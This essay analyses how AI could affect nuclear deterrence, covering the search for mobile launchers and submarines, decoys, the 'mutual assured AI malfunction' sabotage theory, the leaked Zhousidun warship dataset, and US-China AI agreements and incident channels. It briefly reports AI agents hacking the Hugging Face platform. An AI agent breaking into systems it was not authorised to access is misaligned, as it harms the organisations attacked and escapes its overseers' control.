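Rivals know where missile silos are, so mobile weapons are the most likely to survive an attack. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move at night or under cloud. The United States has submarines, silos and bombers but no such trucks, because the public would not accept them on the roads.

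Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A single submarine that escapes an attack may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Hidden weapons deter a rival only if the rival knows they exist. Williams (2020) explains in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that a state makes it known that it has warheads at sea, because it wants its rival to know its strength, but keeps their location secret.

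### How AI could narrow the search

Satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts already produce more data than analysts can study. Engineers could train software on pictures of mobile launchers, which China shows off in parades, and have it scan new images for similar vehicles.

A sighting goes out of date quickly. If a launcher drives at speed *v*, and a missile arrives a time *t* after the sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of

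π(*vt*)².

A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the longest flight time for a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. After ten minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. AI could shrink the area by updating the launcher's position while the missile is in flight, but Horowitz points out that the update also has to reach the missile. The launcher's owner can respond simply by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area.

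To find submarines, AI would combine weak clues from sonar, from magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and from radar satellites that search for wakes. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into 3 million squares, and its sonar wrongly reports a submarine in one square in 10,000. Each sweep produces 300 false contacts. If a second sensor has the same error rate and its errors are independent, counting only the contacts that both report reduces false contacts to about one in every 33 sweeps. But if each sensor detects a real submarine half the time, both detect it only a quarter of the time. Better software can improve this trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines, but can't remove it.

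### The evidence on detection

The most thorough recent studies suggest that missile submarines will remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, assessed several technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He notes that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines are getting quieter.

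Some submarines depend on hiding more than others. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay near home in "bastions", waters that ships, aircraft and mines can defend.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is much less reassuring. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by about 90%. The leading state could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, laser satellites to see up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow what the satellites found. Sanchez's finding on satellites is direct evidence against spotting wakes by radar. Pimpale also says that wakes are visible only in certain conditions, and lower costs would help only if those conditions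 were common enough.

But forecasts such as Stefanick's could fail if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Stefanick's 20 years of progress would then take two. Seawater would still block radar, though, and people would still have to build and deploy the new sensors.

The evidence is less reassuring about launchers, because AI already recognises vehicles in pictures well. Even before modern AI, Li concluded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) that China's DF-31 missiles were not certain to survive an American nuclear attack, though he questioned whether a proposed space radar could track them continuously.

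### Forty launchers

Suppose a state has 40 hidden launchers, and let *q* be the chance that a rival finds and destroys a given launcher before it fires. The expected number of survivors is 40 × (1 − *q*). If the losses are independent, the chance that none survives is *q*⁴⁰.

| Belief about *q* | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed to expect 20 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
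| 50% | 20 | 1 in a trillion | 40 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 95% | 2 | 13% | 400 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% | 2,000 |

Suppose the true figure is 50 per cent, but the owner sees new satellites, hears the rival boast about its AI, and comes to believe it is 95. The owner then expects two launchers to survive instead of 20. Even if the AI has not found any more launchers, the owner might build another 360, send the existing ones out of their bases at the first sign of a crisis, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. The rival could mistake any of these steps for preparations to strike first.

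Some governments may already be inclined to believe the higher figures. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, reported in a workshop summary that Russia and China appear to think they are still vulnerable to an American first strike.

The purpose of new sensors is also hard to judge. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese network, reaching from the seabed to space, that makes it harder for American submarines to hide. Stefanick points out that sensors near home are well suited to protecting a country's own submarines. An American planner who knew where every sensor was could still misjudge what the network was for. In a conventional war, a navy hunting attack submarines might also threaten missile submarines without meaning to.

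### When one method finds them all

The table assumes that finding one launcher makes it no easier to find the next. But all 40 may use the same netting and follow the same routines, so software that learns to recognise one could recognise the rest. Success in finding launchers and submarines may also be linked, since Pimpale proposes using the same radar satellites to look for both.

In each row below, every launcher has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed.

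| How the detections are linked | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 1.5% |
| Half the time the search gets 99% of launchers, otherwise 81% | 4 | 33% |
| Nine times in ten it gets them all, otherwise none | 4 | 90% |

An owner who looked only at expected survivors would see no difference between the rows. An attacker who can't accept even one retaliatory missile would find the last row by far the most tempting, even though it carries a one-in-ten chance that all 40 survive.

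If retaliation would be 1,000 times as bad as victory would be good, the attacker should strike only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of destroying everything. If it detects each launcher independently, its chance of missing any given one must be no more than about 1 in 40,000. If a single method finds either all the launchers or none, the attacker must be 99.9 per cent sure that the method will work on the day. The attacker can practise tracking in peacetime, but as Winter-Levy notes, nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine at once.

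### Striking the AI project first

While discussing *The Age of AI*, Schmidt said there was no theory of deterrence for the AI era, but he later helped propose one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They warn that a state with a large lead might be able to find a rival's submarines and launchers and so disarm the rival, which would have reason to act before then. Under the theory they propose, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival such dominance, and each would hold back because it knew this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

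The studies above give little support to the claim that AI like today's could find the submarines. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the assumptions that leaders will notice the danger in time, prefer sabotage to building more launchers, and expect the victim not to treat sabotage as the start of a war.

MAIM also requires each state to know a great deal about its rival's AI. A government that acts too early attacks a project that was no threat, but Pimpale warns that if it waits too long, the rival will already have trained the AI it needs. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states could define reliable signs that a project was nearing the tipping point. She adds that developing a capability doesn't mean armed forces can use it. A state might therefore sabotage a laboratory whose software was years away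 from guiding a missile. She accepts, however, that threats to data centres, power supplies and chips could influence a rival.

More broadly, Lonergan warns against treating "military AI" as one thing with one effect on deterrence. That caution fits the evidence here, which differs between trucks and submarines and between American and Chinese submarines. She also suggests that deterrence may work better if AI helps states judge a rival's capabilities and intentions. But the effect depends on what a state learns. Learning that a rival has 40 working launchers should make it more careful, while learning where they are parked could make it less careful.

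### AI that helps the hider

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist expects AI to increase uncertainty in war. Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasons in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Sensors can fail and enemies can plant false information, so a searcher needs a theory of which data to ignore, and the data can't establish such a theory beyond doubt.

The other reason comes from computer science. If each of 40 reports could be true or false, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Ten more reports may rule out many of them, but they also multiply the number to consider by 1,024. Geist argues that computing a complete picture of a battlefield can therefore take impossibly long, however good the computer is. Lin notes that this holds for the worst cases. The software may still work well in ordinary cases, or when an approximate answer is enough.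 This limits Geist's argument, because someone searching for trucks doesn't need a complete picture of the battlefield.

Geist's case for deception is more convincing. According to another review, Karadeniz (2025), Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that combine AI-made fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Simple decoys could also protect many launchers. If the owner of the 40 launchers adds 160 decoys that the rival's software can't tell from the real thing, the rival has 200 targets. With 100 warheads to spare, it would destroy about half the launchers even if it had located every one, leaving an expected 20 survivors, as in the top row of the first table.

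The owner of a hidden nuclear force can test decoys against its own detection software but not against its rival's, so it may overestimate how well they work. However, the decoys only have to leave the rival unsure whether it has found the whole force.

### Whose uncertainty?

Geist and those who fear a first strike are partly talking about different people's uncertainty.

| | The owner trusts its hiding places | The owner fears they are known |
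|---|---|---|
| **The searcher doubts it has found everything** | Neither has a reason to strike first | The searcher is deterred, but the owner may fire on a false alarm |
| **The searcher thinks it has found everything** | The searcher may launch a surprise attack | Both have a reason to strike first |

Decoys help both by reducing the searcher's confidence and by increasing the owner's, as they should. An unexplained breakthrough in a rival's AI, however, may only frighten the owner. If the searcher doesn't trust the breakthrough, this is the top right-hand case, where the searcher's uncertainty deters it from attacking but the owner's uncertainty is dangerous.

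The Cold War provides some evidence about how countries act when they can find some of a rival's hidden nuclear forces. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviets were slow to adapt. The United States could never have found all the Soviet nuclear weapons at once, and it didn't attack. This fits the idea that leaders want near certainty before attacking, but American leaders had many other reasons not to start a nuclear war.

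Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. This doubt is also an assumption about leaders. The Patriot crews of 2003 believed their computer, though they had a minute to decide, while a president planning a first strike would have much longer.

### Confidence and automation

Horowitz is more concerned with how the state that owns the nuclear weapons reacts. In his view, a state that is sure it could launch a second strike has little reason to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways, but one that fears losing its weapons within minutes may accept launch on warning, an automatic trigger or uncrewed nuclear weapons.

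Horowitz's examples fit the argument. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of their nuclear forces, and in 2016 the general in charge of the bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait off an enemy coast for years. But Horowitz also suggests that autocratic leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, which fits the examples equally well. China could help show which explanation is right. If its growing arsenal made it more confident and it still adopted risky automation, distrust of soldiers would look like the better explanation.

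Not all nuclear automation is dangerous. Horowitz points out that software that recognizes a missile launch faster could give leaders more time to think. However, engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, so its owner might not know how often it would raise a false alarm.

Horowitz's argument depends on what a state believes about its own nuclear forces, and that belief depends partly on a rival's AI, which the state can't inspect. A state that exaggerates how well its AI can find submarines might push its rival towards launch on warning, and would then be the target if the rival's sensors gave a false alarm. It could try to reassure the rival by admitting that the AI doesn't work very well, but the rival would have little reason to believe it, since a state that could find the submarines would say the same.

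## What rivals can learn about each other's military AI

A government that can't believe what a rival says about its AI can look for evidence the rival didn't mean to release. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came across 608 pictures of warships on Roboflow, a website where people share images for training software. Most showed American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, and somebody had drawn boxes around the ships' radars and missile launchers. The collection was called *Zhousidun*, or "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese nickname for Aegis, the American combat system that uses those radars and launchers.

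### Rebuilding the software from its pictures

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, estimated what software trained on these pictures could do. They trained YOLOv8, a free and widely used program for finding objects in images, on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a program both for finding the right objects and for not marking wrong ones. A box counted as correct if

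(area shared by the program's box and the true box) ÷ (total area the two boxes cover) ≥ 0.5.

The program scored 0.926, which many people who work on targeting would consider good. The score probably overstates the program's performance a little, because the researchers reported the highest score from the training run, and luck affects a test of only 51 pictures more than a larger one.

They then built a computer model of a destroyer at sea and viewed it from many angles, as a small drone or a satellite might. The last two columns below convert their results into counts for every 100 radars and launchers in view.

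| View of the simulated destroyer | Score | Parts found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All angles | 0.45 | 26 | 4 |
| From the side and above | 0.49 | 31 | 5 |
| Almost straight down, like a satellite | 0.34 | 18 | 2 |

The program missed most of the parts but was usually right about those it marked. How much the misses matter depends on the task. Aiming at a particular radar requires the program to find that radar, but finding the ship only requires it to mark at least one of four parts. If the misses were independent, it would do that in 55 per cent of satellite-like views (1 − 0.82⁴). They probably aren't, since haze or an odd angle would hide all four parts at once.

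Gupta and colleagues doubted that any military would field software this poor, and thought a small number of real images could turn it into a powerful detector. A Chinese navy system might therefore be much better than their copy, because the navy can photograph destroyers from its own aircraft, while whoever made *Zhousidun* relied on news photographs and Google Earth screenshots. It's also possible that no such system exists. The uploader's username pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the author was a university researcher, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer. Some of the drop in the score may have come from the simulated ship, which YOLOv8 had never been trained to recognise.

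The study is better evidence of what anyone could do with public pictures in 2023. Gupta and colleagues argue that states are unlikely to have better vision software than the public does, so differences between systems come mostly from the training data. If they are right, an analyst who finds a rival's data can reproduce much of the rival's system. But armed forces guard their data closely, and the researchers think somebody published this dataset by accident.

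The boxes also leave the strategy unclear. Software that finds a ship's radars could guide a small drone into one, blinding the ship without sinking it. It could also help distinguish destroyers from other ships, which programs often confuse when they analyze the whole vessel.

### Why software is hard to count

People misjudged warships by their appearance long before AI. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet ships in the Cold War looked formidable because their missiles and antennas were visible on deck. American ships had far better technology but looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull.

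The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. There is no comparable way to distinguish two drones that look the same but carry different software.

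Suppose satellites count 100 armed drones at a border base. The drones look the same whether their software makes them hold fire or shoot back after a warning shot. If engineers finish better software on Monday, they can copy it to all 100 drones by Tuesday without building anything a satellite could photograph. The drones' fighting strength could therefore change overnight, whereas a missile force takes years to build, which gives a rival time to notice. A spy who steals the software on Wednesday learns how the drones behave only until the next update.

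Civilian AI makes military AI even harder to count. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the same data, algorithms and computers can serve civilian and military purposes, and that large general-purpose models are cheap to convert from one to the other. A model that handles customers' questions could also analyse intelligence. Hickey considers computing power the most promising of these inputs to monitor, but a data centre that models the climate can also run military simulations.

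Rivals have one advantage with commercial models because they can often question them directly. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, and that China called the accusation groundless. A rival could put a crisis scenario to the public version of a model such as Claude 1,000 times and count how often it gave each answer. The rival would still have to guess how the military had set up its own version.

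### Showing a weapon or hiding it

Owners can also choose to show what they have. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) studied capabilities that work only while the rival doesn't know about them, such as a way to switch off its missiles by exploiting a software flaw. A secret capability can't deter anyone, but a rival who learns about it may fix the flaw. They argue that a state should reveal such a capability when the political gain exceeds the military loss. The loss depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the rival could respond.

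| | The rival can respond quickly | The rival needs years |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has no substitute** | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| **The state has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives a clear case of concealing a capability and a clear case of revealing one. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications. The Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the flaws it exploited, so the Americans kept it secret. But in 1983 the Americans released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. They had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence force would have been slow to change its procedures.

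In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines secret, until a spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviets, who began keeping their missile submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of this ability and talked about it openly, even to Congress. Long explained in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the Americans had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the tracking.

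An AI weapon differs from these examples because the flaw that matters is in the owner's own equipment. Showing the weapon gives the rival a chance to find a trick that beats it, as the encirclement beat KataGo. Let *g* be the gain in deterrence from showing it, *v* the value of a weapon that nobody knows how to beat, and *q* the chance that showing it leads the rival to a trick. The owner should show it if

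*g* > *q* × *v*.

With a value of 100 and invented figures for the rest, the choice might look like this:

| What the rival sees | Gain | Chance it finds a trick | Expected loss | Worth showing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filmed demonstration | 10 | 2% | 2 | Yes |
| Daily patrols on the border | 20 | 15% | 15 | Yes, narrowly |
| Exports, so that it can buy a copy | 25 | 60% | 60 | No |

The owner can't look up the values in the third column and may underestimate them, as KataGo's users probably would have. If the true chance for the patrols were 30 per cent, they would lose more than they gained.

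States have sometimes escaped this trade-off by showing that a weapon works while hiding how it works. The United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. This may work less well for learned software, because the program that beat KataGo needed a great many games against it but no explanation of how it worked. An owner should therefore worry more about how many attempts a demonstration gives a rival than about how much it reveals of the system's workings.

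Green and Long's reasoning also suggests that a rival with a trick that works against a weapon should keep it secret until a war, because the trick would probably be hard to replace and the owner could quickly retrain the weapon against that particular version. The owner therefore can't take a lack of successful attacks in peacetime as evidence that its weapon is sound.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform worse than expected in battle if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. In CSIS's crisis game, players who didn't know how capable their rival's AI was chose heavier strikes. A state could wait until a crisis to reveal the weapon, but Long thinks this has limited value because the rival can back down, fix its weakness and return two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is more favourable, arguing that a state might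 reveal a weapon in a crisis instead of using force, or to reduce the risk in a contest of nerves.

### What states have agreed

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that more than 50 states endorsed. Neither China nor Russia joined at the launch. The principles include rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but Hickey wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear how such principles would affect testing in practice. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

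In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define an incident. The American one refers to "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

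After Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen describes the agreement as covering major military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without that explanation, the two governments could disagree about whether a crew supervising Patriot in automatic mode is "involved", since the crew can stop a shot but doesn't approve it.

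On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva under the UN's convention on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a deal (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

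| Agreement | What it tells a rival about a particular weapon |
|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | That the owner accepts testing in principle, but no results |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Nothing it can check, though a leader who broke the promise would be breaking a public one |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Whatever officials choose to tell each other |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Possibly, soon after an event, whether the owner calls it an accident |
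| Trump and Xi on military decisions, 2026 | Nothing until they define "involved" |
| UN decision, 2026 | Nothing yet, although the talks show which states resist limits |

Only the incident channel would pass on information about a specific event. The others may still be useful as statements of intent, and a government that has promised human control may find abandoning it more embarrassing.

### Calling the other side after an accident

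Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities to set up an incident channel, even if they don't yet trust each other. He suggested named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Lim and Kok cite the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents as the kind of incident that might need explaining. If similar agents broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would urgently want to know whether the US government had ordered the attack.

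Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the answer. Suppose a drone from state B shoots down an aircraft from state A, and A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it was an accident. B would always call after an accident, but would also call, and lie, after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. If B calls, the chance that it was an accident rises to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71 per cent.

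If B would call whether or not it meant to attack, A learns nothing from the call, for the reason Fearon gave about claims that a bluffer can make as easily as an honest state. B can be more convincing if it also does something that a deliberate attacker would hate to do, such as grounding all its drones for a day. If only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers would do that, the probability that B did not intend the attack rises to 91 per cent.

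In the same model, relying on the channel can be dangerous. If A expects a call after every accident, silence looks like proof of an attack, even if someone called and nobody answered. When American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two sides will use the new mechanism effectively.

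When B calls, it may not know why the software fired. It can quickly establish that nobody gave an order to fire, but finding the cause may take months. If a company built the software, it may have noticed the problem before the government did, but Harjani points out that the proposal doesn't involve the private sector. Once the cause is known, B has a reason to keep it secret. If glare from a wet road confused the drone, A could use that knowledge to confuse it again. B could report the accident and the grounding without revealing the cause, but this would reassure A less.

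A communication channel between rival governments would do little during an exchange of fire between automated weapons, which might be over before officials could talk. The channel could still affect what both governments do in the following hour.

### Sharing test methods

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting anyone's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI and consider these measures useful in the meantime. Armed forces could, for example, exchange their testing methods. The United States already publishes its rules for testers in Directive 3000.09.

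Common testing methods would help both sides interpret each other's claims. If A and B counted failures the same way and tried equally hard to trick their own weapons, "3,000 trials without a failure" would mean roughly the same thing in both countries. That would remove one source of disagreement about who would win a war, though B would still have to trust A's number.

States exchanging information about their tests would have to withhold the conditions of each test. A rival that learned that a drone's live trials had all taken place in desert daylight would know to attack at night in a forest. States could more safely share how they search for failures, how they define a near miss, and when an update requires new tests.

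### Inspecting the model itself

A stronger proposal would let inspectors examine the software. They could check whether two copies are identical by computing a cryptographic hash of each, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If A's drone had passed a joint test, B's inspectors could return a month later and confirm that it still carried the same policy, but they couldn't show that A would keep that policy installed after they left.

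Even an unaltered file doesn't show how the drone will behave in a war. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while there is no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Trials that found no failures wouldn't be enough either, because an enemy will search for failures the trials missed.

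Inspectors given a copy of the policy could also use it for that search. B could train an attacker against it in millions of simulated battles. Hickey draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that inspections are more likely to expose military weaknesses when a technology is built into many parts of an armed force. An owner might therefore refuse an inspection even if it was confident that its drones would hold fire as promised.

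Nuclear arms control never verified how the other side would behave. Inspectors who counted warheads learned nothing about whether a leader would use them, but the count was still useful because it limited how much damage the other side could do. The objection that nobody can verify an AI model's behaviour is strong, but states could likewise regulate the features of AI weapons that inspectors can see and leave the model's behaviour unregulated. Hickey, who uses the intermediate-range missile treaty as his case study, proposes constraints on particular weapon platforms, among other measures. A treaty might allow no more than 50 armed drones within 100 kilometres of a border, and satellites could help to check this whatever software the drones carried.

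Under such a limit, B would still be unsure how well the 50 drones fight or when they would fire, but the harm from a wrong guess would be capped. The limit would also require a treaty. New START, the model for such treaties, limited American and Russian nuclear warheads but expired in February 2026.
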